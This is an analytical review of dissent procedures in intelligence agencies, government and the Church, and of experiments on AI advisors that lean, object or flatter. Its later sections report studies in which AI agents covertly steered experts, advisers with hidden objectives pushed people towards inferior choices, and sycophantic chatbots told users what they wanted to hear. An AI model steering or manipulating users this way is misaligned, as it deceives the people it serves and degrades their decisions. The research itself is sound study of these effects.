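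*Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) argues that Israeli intelligence largely recognised the threat but failed to convey it forcefully enough. Accounts differ on who was to blame. Some junior officers say their seniors ignored them. Military sources, however, told an Israeli broadcaster that Unit 8200 had failed to draw clear conclusions, and that one officer who saw the significance of a key report discussed it only with other junior people.

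After aides woke him at 3:30 on the morning of the attack, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, ordered military intelligence to review its information and question the idea that Hamas didn't want war. Hanauer and Connell describe this as the first known request from a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza. The attack began about three hours later, so the request came too late to help much.

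The leaders' indifference to the official dissenter was somewhat reasonable. The unit's job was to contradict the main assessment, so its objection in September 2023 was not in itself a sign of war, and someone had to take the time to check its argument.

Israel has so far responded mainly by producing more dissent. The Jerusalem Post reports that the unit is due to grow to the size of a brigade and to second-guess essentially all the work of the analysis division and Unit 8200. A larger unit might well find evidence like V.'s and show it to commanders. But it will also raise far more objections, and the reported plan does not require commanders to answer them. Fear may also be an obstacle. In August 2026 the October Council, which represents bereaved families and survivors and campaigns for a state inquiry, reported that military personnel were still afraid to raise warnings, according to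 *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026).

Since 1971, US diplomats have been able to object to policy through the State Department's "dissent channel", and the department's policy planning staff must give them a substantive reply. In July 2021, 23 members of the embassy in Kabul sent a cable through the channel warning that the Afghan capital could fall soon after American troops left. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, later said he had read the cable and replied to it. Kabul fell in August, before the withdrawal was complete. A duty to reply makes it likely that somebody will read an objection, but officials can still reply and change too little.

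AI advisors make it very easy to produce objections, but producing them wasn't the main difficulty in any of these cases. In the school example, a rule requiring the minister to answer the strongest objection in writing before the closure order takes effect might help the health ministry more than an assistant that supplies ten more objections.

### Many advocates instead of one critic

In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy as an alternative to the single appointed critic. Officials who actually favour different policies argue for them before the president. A neutral manager, whom George called the custodian, keeps the debate fair by getting information and staff to the weaker side, bringing in advocates for options that nobody is defending, and staying out of the argument.

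George's method is demanding. It requires advocates with roughly comparable influence, competence, information and analytical support, a president who takes part, and enough time for a real debate. In the school case, the education ministry would use its own analysts to argue for keeping schools open, and the custodian would make sure those analysts had the same infection data as the health ministry.

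George worried that a devil's advocate could make leaders feel they had considered the alternatives when they hadn't. The usual example is George Ball, a senior State Department official who argued against escalating the Vietnam War in the 1960s. Ball was sincere, but President Johnson's circle came to treat him as the in-house devil's advocate. James Thomson, a former official, wrote in 1968 that this arrangement left everyone comfortable, since Ball had spoken up for his beliefs and the others had given him a hearing, while the war continued to escalate. Ball's case suggests that calling someone a devil's advocate can make even sincere dissent easy to dismiss.

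Israeli inquiries have repeatedly recommended something close to multiple advocacy. In *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*, Roll (2025) traces the idea to a 1963 commission, which wanted the foreign ministry to provide assessments independent of military intelligence. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the 1973 failure, also recommended an analysis unit in the spy agency Mossad and an intelligence adviser to the prime minister from outside the army. Governments only partly carried out these recommendations, and Roll mainly blames military intelligence's resistance and politicians' lack of interest.

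In 1973 a single Israeli agency was responsible for assessing Egypt and Syria. Partial reforms had changed the system by 2023, when military intelligence shared responsibility for Gaza with Shin Bet, the domestic security service. Both agencies and the political leadership still believed that Israel had deterred Hamas, and the attack surprised them.

The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, whom Milshtein (2026) quotes in *50 years and one day*, thinks the problem was deeper in 2023 than in 1973. In 1973 many people in military intelligence warned of war and their chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Multiple advocacy could have helped in 1973, when there were real advocates on both sides. It helps much less when almost everyone shares the same assumption, just as adding a second AI model helps little if it makes the same errors as the first.

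### Measuring the techniques

Intelligence agencies have rarely tested these procedures on their own work. An early attempt, a 2016 pilot study by the research organisation RAND, compared intelligence reports that used structured techniques with reports that didn't. Hanauer and Connell quote its finding that reports using the techniques "addressed a broader range of potential outcomes and implications". But analysts may have chosen the techniques when they had more time or when the question already had many possible answers. The study also didn't show that the broader reports were more accurate.

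Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of twelve techniques grew out of the dissertation cited earlier in support of devil's advocacy, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. Coulthart also found support for the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed to stop people from settling on the first plausible explanation. Analysts using this method list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

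A review published in 2023 backed devil's advocacy but not the analysis of competing hypotheses. One likely reason for the disagreement is that better evidence had appeared in between. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just been trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses. They all judged the probabilities of competing hypotheses in an invented case with known correct answers. The trained analysts were somewhat better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent than the untrained group's. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts worked much better, cutting the error by 61%.

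The reviews also combine different measures of success. A technique can lead people to consider more possibilities, write a report that judges rate more highly, or estimate probabilities more accurately, and it may do one without the others. Most experiments on devil's advocacy used rated reports, while the 2018 experiment checked probabilities against correct answers, which is a harder test. Devil's advocacy may therefore look better partly because nobody has tested it that way with working analysts. The reviews' agreement on devil's advocacy is also weaker evidence if both relied on the same management experiments of the 1980s and 1990s.

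None of these tests covered the problem of deception. Hamas stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another Palestinian group, in August 2022 and May 2023. An analyst filling in Heuer's table would probably have counted this as evidence against an imminent Hamas attack, which seems to be what Hamas wanted.

### The Church's reform of 1983

The Catholic Church ran the oldest programme of official dissent for almost four centuries, until Pope John Paul II drastically reduced it in 1983. He ended the courtroom-style contest over candidates for sainthood, and each case now rests on a historical study of the candidate's life. The promoter of the faith kept his title but no longer had to argue against every candidate. His main task became chairing the theologians who judge the case.

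Supporters of devil's advocacy sometimes treat the removal of the Catholic Church's devil's advocate as a natural experiment, because the number of new saints then rose sharply. John Paul II canonised 482 people, more than the combined total of all his predecessors since the office was created. These supporters infer that the devil's advocate had been stopping many candidates.

The comparison has several problems. The same reform simplified the procedure and shortened the wait after a candidate's death, and the Church also began to require fewer miracles. John Paul II wanted saints from more parts of the world, so he would probably have canonised more people under the old rules too. Group ceremonies for martyrs from Korea, Vietnam and China account for 340 of the 482 canonisations. Almost all of these martyrs had been beatified, the step before sainthood, under the old system, so the devil's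 advocate had not stopped them at that stage.

Even a clean comparison would show only that the critic reduced approvals. We could not tell whether he improved decisions, because there is no independent way to check which candidates deserved to be saints. The rise in approvals could mean more mistaken approvals, fewer mistaken rejections, or both.

The Church can still hear from sincere opponents, too. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, officials interviewed the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had written a hostile book about her. She was beatified in 2003 and became a saint in 2016.

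### Famous failures and missing successes

Official dissenters get the most attention when they were right and nobody listened. To judge how useful they are, we would also need to know about the cases in which they were right and heeded, wrong and heeded, or wrong and ignored, but the historical record covers the four kinds very unevenly.

| | Disaster followed | No disaster followed |
|---|---|---|
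| **Dissenter warned** | Inquiries and journalists find the warning afterwards | Few people record it, even if the warning prevented the disaster |
| **Dissenter didn't warn** | Inquiries report an intelligence failure | Nobody has a reason to write about it |

The left-hand column can give a rough idea of how often dissenters object before something goes wrong, but not of how often they object when the plan or assessment is sound. A unit that predicted war every month would seem to have foreseen any war that broke out. Case histories also cannot give a rescue rate or a harm rate, because they seldom record the decisions that leaders changed after an objection, let alone whether the change was an improvement.

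A successful warning can be recorded as a mistake. Documents that Israel captured during the war show that Hamas came close to a mass invasion three times before October 2023, most recently in April 2023. Israeli intelligence warned of danger that April, and when no attack came, officers treated the warning as a false alarm and a waste of resources. Some reports suggest that Hamas called off the attack because it noticed Israeli forces preparing. If so, the warning worked, but its apparent failure gave officers another reason to dismiss V. a few months later.

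## How individuals act on AI advice that leans, agrees or objects

People often consult an AI system alone, with no colleague there to object. The problem structured dissent has to correct therefore depends on how readily a person follows the assistant and whether they notice doing so. Studies of this measure at least three outcomes, which often differ: whether people like the assistant, whether it changes what they think or choose, and whether their decisions improve.

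### An agent with a randomly chosen opinion

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that AI agents write the code and run the numbers, while experts decide what to measure, how to read ambiguous evidence and what to do next. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

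Participants analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and considered it worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3–4%. Each participant worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then submitted an estimate of the effect and a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists five decisions they faced during the analysis, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend.

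| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison | Levels of productivity, adjusted for differences between farms | Changes over time in advised and other farms |
| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

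A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants didn't know about the coin flips.

On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so reversing the agent's lean changed the probability that a participant chose a given option by 72 percentage points. When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

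Usually, though, the participant had no stated position to abandon. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent gave its view first in 77% of the decisions. In 39% of them the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = .069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the earlier analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A minister could likewise decide for themselves whether to close schools after an assistant had already decided that the analysis would count infections and leave out lost schooling.

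Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Nobody guessed that someone had set the agent's position in advance. Participants who followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else.

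Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, although participants who didn't mention the AI weren't necessarily deceiving themselves. People who find an argument convincing will naturally give it as their reason, whoever supplied it.

The trial probably overstates how strongly an ordinary agent advocates, since the agent in the trial had instructions to do so. It also used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started.

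But agents lean even without such instructions. With no assigned lean, the agent settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. This may be worse in one respect than a random lean, which would push different analysts in different directions, because a hundred health ministries using the same model could all be pushed the same way and take their agreement as confirmation.

### Influence and error

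Both options were defensible, so the trial measured influence rather than error. It can't give a rescue rate or a harm rate, or show that anyone relied too much on the agent in the usual sense, because those judgments require a right answer to compare with. It is not obviously a mistake to take a reasonable suggestion when you have no view on the question and an hour to finish.

The agent also helped considerably with the parts of the work that had right answers. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A dissent procedure that made analysts distrust the agent's code as well as its judgement calls could easily do more harm than good.

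The 60% switching rate should still concern anyone designing an AI objector. A coin flip decided which view the agent opposed, so its objections didn't depend on which option was better. If people gave way equally often to sound and unsound objections, the rescue rate $r$ would equal the harm rate $h$, and the break-even point $r/(r+h)$ would be 50%. Dissent would then make anyone who was right more than half the time less accurate. People presumably resist a plainly wrong objection more than a defensible one, which would raise the break-even point, but this trial can't show by how much.

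Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each scenario had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best under the stated constraints. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden objective of promoting an inferior option, and a third had the same objective plus a set of established influence tactics.

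The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants still called the first misaligned adviser helpful and 79% the second, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. People noticed some difference, but far too little to protect them from the bad advice. Because the experimenters built these advisers to mislead, the result is better evidence of how badly helpfulness ratings can fail than of how often ordinary advice goes wrong.

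How much work people delegate also seems to matter. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals who thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more likely to accept finishing less so that they could break the task into parts and check the agent's output. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the heavy delegators may have been weaker at data science. Anthropic's trial compared work with and without an agent, so the fall in serious flaws it found doesn't contradict these results.

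### Flattering advice that narrowed disagreement

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving theirs. But an assistant can flatter the user's view once it knows it. KIberblick's version avoids this by having users privately write down which way they lean before they type the prompt.

In Batista and Griffiths's Bayesian model, two users who lean in opposite directions end up further apart after consulting an assistant. The same should happen with real people if they take flattery at face value. Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) tested this with real choices. They recruited about 1,500 American adults and used 30 tasks that other economists had assembled, which made it harder to pick tasks that would give a particular result. The tasks included dividing money between savings and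 an investment fund, estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much to give a stranger.

Each person did ten tasks. For each one, they read the problem, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The default opening message to the chatbot included the user's leaning. Half of the conversations used a chatbot with ordinary instructions, and half used one with an added instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning.

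| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Extra chance of raising an argument if it supported the user | 29 points | 59 points |
| Change in the gap between users with opposite leanings | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 (no clear effect) |

The gap between the two sides was about one standard deviation without a chatbot, so the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by roughly a fifth, even though most of its arguments favoured what the user already thought. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen.

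The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, but only 10 of these results were even weakly significant. The gap widened significantly in only one task, how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, and that result was only weakly significant. The headline figure is also somewhat inflated because three tasks offered only two options, and someone already at one end of a two-point scale can move only towards the other. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's stated certainty in those tasks instead of their choices, the narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations.

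A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because two officials can come to agree by adopting the same mistake from the same assistant. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot did improve accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations, even though it measurably flattered its users. On the subjective tasks, people only became more confident that they had chosen well, and nobody can check whether they had.

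Both experiments fit the idea that people shift strongly towards whatever an assistant tells them. In Anthropic's trial, the assistant gave a randomly chosen opinion, and people's choices followed it. Here, the assistant mixed flattery with some real information, and the information seems to have had more effect.

### How users can discount flattery and still respond to it

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect flattery and allow for it. A stripped-down version of the idea needs only a few symbols. Let $s$ be how strongly the assistant's information favours closing the schools, with negative numbers favouring keeping them open. Let $\ell$ be +1 for a minister who leans towards closure and −1 for one who leans against it, and let $k$ be the amount of flattery the assistant adds. The minister then hears

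$$m = s + k\ell$$

A minister who expects flattery of size $\hat{k}$ subtracts it, and infers

$$\hat{s} = m - \hat{k}\ell = s + (k - \hat{k})\ell$$

Suppose the information mildly favours closure, with $s = 2$, and the assistant flatters each minister by shifting its advice 3 points towards their view. The minister who favours closure hears 5, and the one who opposes it hears −1. If both expect a 3-point shift, both infer 2 and so agree about what the assistant knows.

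They still respond to changes in the advice. If the first minister hears 6 instead of 5, the inferred value rises from 2 to 3, because enthusiasm beyond the usual amount looks like information. Unexpected flattery misleads people in the same way. If a developer raises $k$ to 5 without telling them, the first minister hears 7 and infers 4, while the second hears −3 and infers 0, so their estimates are now 4 points apart on the same facts.

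Two results fit this account. The narrowing nearly disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot, which flattered people more than they were used to. People who used AI tools at least weekly also converged more than those who used them less, as you'd expect if experience teaches people how much to subtract. This second result is only a correlation, since frequent users may differ in other ways.

The more sycophantic chatbot also mentioned fewer objective facts and gave the right answer less often. A minister can discount an assistant's agreement, but scepticism won't reveal a hospital roster that the assistant never mentioned. For experienced users, such omissions are probably the more serious harm of sycophancy.

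The formula works equally well for an adviser that always objects, if $k$ is negative. A minister who knows that the adviser exaggerates the case against every plan can add the missing points back, but one who doesn't know will overreact and may drop a sound plan. Such an adviser therefore needs to be open about its role and similarly harsh from week to week, so that users can learn how much to discount its objections.

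Conlon and Schwardmann also found that convergence was correlated with the balance of arguments and the number of facts in a conversation. Longer chats and more questions from the chatbot didn't go with more convergence, and flattery didn't make criticism easier to accept. Opposing arguments counted for about as much as supporting ones, so criticism doesn't seem to have extra influence just because the user hasn't thought of it. These are correlations too, but they suggest that designers of a dissent procedure should consider the content of objections before their tone.

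The stakes in this experiment were at most a few dollars, and nobody had defended their leaning in public. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that flattery may have stronger effects when a decision touches people's identity. Results from people pricing coffee may not hold for a minister who has already announced the closure on television.

### Which assistant people prefer

People in that experiment rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the reverse. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants, one that agreed, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to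 the assistant that agreed.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared different levels of flattery. Ordinary language models already flatter, so Ibrahim and colleagues had to run their neutral assistant's replies through a second step that removed validating language. Their participants chose between flattery and no flattery, while Conlon and Schwardmann's compared the normal amount with more. People may like roughly the amount that chatbots already supply. They are also more likely to want sympathy with a personal dilemma than with a tax calculation.

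People who picked the agreeing assistant tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ reliably in the share who said their choice gave the most useful advice. The problem with offering dissent only on request is that most people may not ask for it. Still, more than two in five chose an assistant that didn't simply agree, and officials preparing a decision may choose differently from people worried about a friendship.

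A longer study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about situations in which they were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical support could carry a real cost. The results separate liking from belief quite clearly:

- **Liking.** People with the agreeing assistant felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with either of the other two. They also reported stronger intentions to act on the advice.
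- **Belief.** They were more certain of their views than people with the challenging assistant, but not reliably more certain than people with the neutral one. Agreement made no detectable difference to intellectual humility, compared with neutrality.
- **Decision quality.** Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether people decided well, and for most of these dilemmas it would be hard to say what a correct decision was.

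The certainty results suggest that challenge may lower certainty more than agreement raises it. Whether that is good depends on how certain people should have been, which is also a problem in interpreting the premortem experiments.

Another of the five studies points to a harm that would not show up in a test of a single conversation. People who talked to the agreeing assistant felt more strongly than those who talked to the neutral one that they had already discussed their situation enough. The effect was modest (d = 0.26, about a quarter of a standard deviation). But if officials react similarly, a minister who has had a pleasant conversation about closure may not call the hospital director who knows how many nurses have children.

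### Designers who faced an antagonist

People can dislike an AI advisor that objects and still use its objections, and some people don't dislike it. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, 45 design students redesigned a city website where residents report potholes, graffiti and similar problems. After a first draft, a third reviewed their work unaided, and another third read steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected. The rest received two rounds of four objections from an AI agent. The agent had deliberately blunt instructions and spoke for groups such as city staff or older residents.

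| Average per student | Unaided review | Written steps | AI antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Reconsidered what makes the design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

The objections changed what students did. One student had planned a chatbot that would resolve every question online. After the agent raised the case of older people without smartphones, the student changed the plan so that the chatbot would record the information and pass the conversation to the city's call centre. Students who reviewed their work without help never rewrote or deleted an idea, although the instructions allowed it.

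Students rated the experience 5.1 out of 7 for enjoyment, which is high for an agent that attacked their work. One said they ignored the aggressive tone and focused on the information. Another felt discouraged because the agent criticised everything.

The study did not establish whether the designs improved. The students' ratings of how well they had met the brief did not differ significantly between the groups, and no independent judge scored the proposals. The agent also did not clearly outperform the written steps, which matched it on reconsideration and came close on edits. With 15 students in each group, the study could have missed a real difference, but a good checklist may supply much of the benefit at almost no cost.

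Some students felt more confident because their ideas had survived "testing" against the agent. That confidence is hard to justify, because the agent had no contact with residents and can't be used to tell how common any of its concerns are. The students could also mark parts of the design as settled before the second round, and 11 of the 15 used this to protect ideas they already had, including the use of chatbots and AI. Letting users steer the objections may make dissent more tolerable, but a minister with the same control could exempt the decision to close the schools from challenge.

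### Firm and receptive opponents

The antagonist was blunt, so it is unclear whether a gentler tone would have worked as well. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, varied the tone in an experiment with 527 Americans on political topics such as postal voting and oil drilling. Most argued with a chatbot that was either adversarial, as in a debate, or collaborative, as in a discussion. A comparison group of 58 wrote an essay instead. Some people had to argue for their own view while the chatbot opposed it, and others had to play devil's advocate while the chatbot defended what they believed.

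When the chatbot opposed people's actual views, it made little difference whether it debated or discussed the issue with them. The gap between how people felt about their own side and the other side shrank by 0.34 standard deviations after debates and 0.27 after discussions, too close to tell apart. People's opinions also moved further towards the other side than they did after writing an essay for their own view. A chatbot that objected firmly didn't provoke the backlash that Zhu and colleagues had expected.

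Style did matter when people played devil's advocate themselves. Collaborative discussions did better than debates at improving feelings about the other side and helping people understand its perspective. People who argued against their own view with a chatbot reported less understanding of the other side than people who wrote the same case alone, probably because the chatbot kept supplying good arguments for what they already believed. The essay groups were small, so this comparison is shaky, but it suggests that if the minister writes the case against closure, the assistant should probably help to build that case and keep its defence of the original plan for later.

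Zhu and colleagues measured attitudes and empathy, not whether anyone reached a better-supported view. Moving towards the other side is an improvement only if you started too far from it. One result was unfavourable, since people who argued for their own view with the chatbot showed less support for democratic norms afterwards than people who wrote the matching essay.

### Confidence and quality among managers

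*Beyond Black Boxes*, a paper on AI systems for business strategy, comes closer to measuring decision quality in professional work. It reports a randomised experiment in which 976 managers worked with a purpose-built system of AI agents, with the general-purpose model GPT-4o, or with no AI. Experienced managers produced better work without becoming overconfident. Highly educated managers became more confident, but their work didn't improve to match.

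These differences between subgroups are less reliable than an overall effect, and a manager can be both experienced and highly educated. If the pattern holds, a tool that works well for a hospital director with twenty years' experience might only make a highly educated new adviser more confident. Asking both how confident they felt afterwards would then wrongly suggest that the tool had helped the adviser more.

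## Experiments with an AI objector in a human group

An AI that raises objections in a meeting might get people to share what they know, or make it easier for a junior analyst to disagree with the minister. Researchers have recently begun to test for these effects. They have also tested AI facilitators, which help a group discuss a decision without arguing against anything. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much the objections themselves add.

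### Objecting to a recommendation or to the majority

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran the first of these experiments, reported in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Their objector used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its clumsier responses are weak evidence of what an AI objector could do now. The findings about how people reacted to it are probably less dated.

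Groups of three read profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions. They then saw the prediction of a program called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and predicted again. The majority's second prediction became the group's decision.

The researchers gave RiskComp a blind spot by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from its training data. It was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% for this group. Participants had practised on eight cases, none of them from the blind spot, and RiskComp got six right. They therefore had no warning that it might do much worse on some later cases.

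The AI objected either to RiskComp's prediction or to what most of the group had first predicted. In some groups it posted three short criticisms at the start and then stayed out of the discussion. In others it took part throughout. GPT-3.5 checked each message people posted and, if the message both analysed the case and supported the view under attack, replied with a sentence or two challenging the reasoning. The experiment covered 350 people in 120 groups, including 24 with no objector.

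| Target of the objections | Form | Groups | Accuracy compared with no objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskComp | Criticisms at the start | 28 | No reliable change |
| RiskComp | Live discussion | 28 | Higher (p = .047) |
| The group's majority | Criticisms at the start | 23 | No reliable change |
| The group's majority | Live discussion | 17 | No reliable change |

Chiang and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy as more appropriate reliance on RiskComp. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, probably no more than about 7 percentage points, and one p-value just under the usual threshold is weak evidence when four objectors were compared. Live objections to RiskComp also had no reliable effect on how often groups followed either its wrong predictions or its right ones, when the researchers analyzed the two separately.

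The improvement came mainly from the kinds of case RiskComp had trained on. That is disappointing, since groups most needed an objector for the kinds it had not trained on. Chiang and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was given RiskComp's predictions but no information about its training data. In the school case, an AI objector would have the same handicap if nobody told it that the ministry's infection forecast was based on a different strain.

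The conditions otherwise favored an objector. RiskComp was right on only about 56% of the cases that groups discussed, so nearly half of the objections to it were justified.

It isn't clear why objecting to the majority had no effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 wasn't persuasive enough, or that the challenge hurt people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Human devil's advocates have had similar trouble with groups that already agree. An objection to RiskComp, by contrast, criticised nobody in the room. But only 17 groups had the live objector to the majority, and the direct comparison between the two targets fell just short of significance (p = .064), so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a ministry would do better to have an AI objector challenge the assistant's briefing note than challenge the officials who have read it.

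Unexpectedly, groups that read the one-off criticisms of RiskComp were slightly more likely to follow RiskComp when it was right (p = .062). The difference may be due to chance. But GPT-3.5's criticisms were under 20 words each and often generic, so they may have reassured people, as weak objections can.

The most accurate groups also had the lowest opinion of their work, so a developer who chose between these designs by users' ratings of their own performance would have rejected the most accurate one. People who had argued with the live objector to RiskComp rated their own performance at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 among those who had only read its opening criticisms. They also found their teammates' information less precise and less useful than people with no objector did. They had written about 200 more words, so they may have noticed more weaknesses in each other's arguments.

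People didn't blame the AI for this, and they rated the live objectors as better and more collaborative than those that only posted criticisms at the start. In the chat logs, a live objector sometimes helped by inviting a quiet member to speak, and in one group it corrected people who had mistaken a 21-year-old defendant for a juvenile. But it also annoyed people by repeating itself and asking again and again about facts that nobody had, and one participant responded, "let the devil dance by its own".

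### Three seniors and one junior

The groups in that experiment were made up of equals. Soohwan Lee and colleagues in South Korea studied groups in which disagreeing could cost a member money. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), they put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors were supposed to decide afterwards whether the junior received a bonus, although everyone got the same pay.

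Each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. Seniors had instructions to protect the company's stability and juniors to show visible results, so the junior usually wanted a bolder choice than the three seniors. Every group made one decision without AI and the other with a GPT-4o system that argued against the emerging consensus.

The system intervened after about eight human messages, which gave each of the four members time to state an opinion and reply to someone else's. One part summarised what the majority seemed to think. Another wrote the objection, acknowledging the group's view before gently questioning it. A third compared the draft with earlier objections and blocked it if it was too similar, to avoid the repetition that had irritated people in the recidivism experiment. In the school case, the system might say that closing schools looks like the cautious choice,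 then ask who will staff the wards if nurses have to stay at home.

With the AI, average satisfaction with the decision process rose from 5.1 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.3 to 5.9. Juniors gained the most. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished, rose too little to rule out chance. One senior called the AI a useful trigger at first but admitted to ignoring it more and more over 20 minutes of discussion.

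*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the system in which a junior member sends dissent to the AI through the private channel mentioned earlier, and the AI rewords it and posts it as its own. With an anonymous suggestion box, everyone in a group of four can guess who wrote the note. Mixing the junior's objections with the AI's was meant to hide even the fact that a colleague disagreed.

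Lee and colleagues tested both versions in the 2026 experiment, with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group made two decisions, the first without AI. For the second, half of the groups received only AI counterarguments, and the other half also had the private channel.

| Juniors' average | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
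| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The interviews suggest why the private channel made juniors feel less safe. Seniors found the AI easy to dismiss, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This didn't hurt the junior when the objection was the AI's own, but when the AI was secretly passing on the junior's opinion, the junior watched three superiors dismiss it and couldn't defend it without revealing whose it was. One junior had expected the AI to bring the idea more recognition and felt intimidated when it didn't.

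Juniors also disliked waiting for the AI's turn to speak, by which time the discussion might have moved on. Some thought the AI made their point too formally. Others wondered who would be responsible if an argument that was only partly theirs changed the decision.

Plain counterarguments avoided these problems and still made disagreement seem normal, without having to persuade the group. Juniors said that they no longer stood out as the only person with a different opinion, and that the atmosphere became more fluid. This resembles the human experiment in which a devil's advocate reduced escalation only in groups that already contained a real dissenter.

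The increase in participation was modest. Juniors with the private channel typed more but sent no more messages than before, and the difference in typing was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Each AI condition also had only 12 juniors. The 2025 and 2026 papers probably share some participants, because the juniors' safety scores with plain counterarguments are identical to two decimal places and some of the interview quotations match. The papers are therefore best treated as one programme of research, not as an experiment and its replication.

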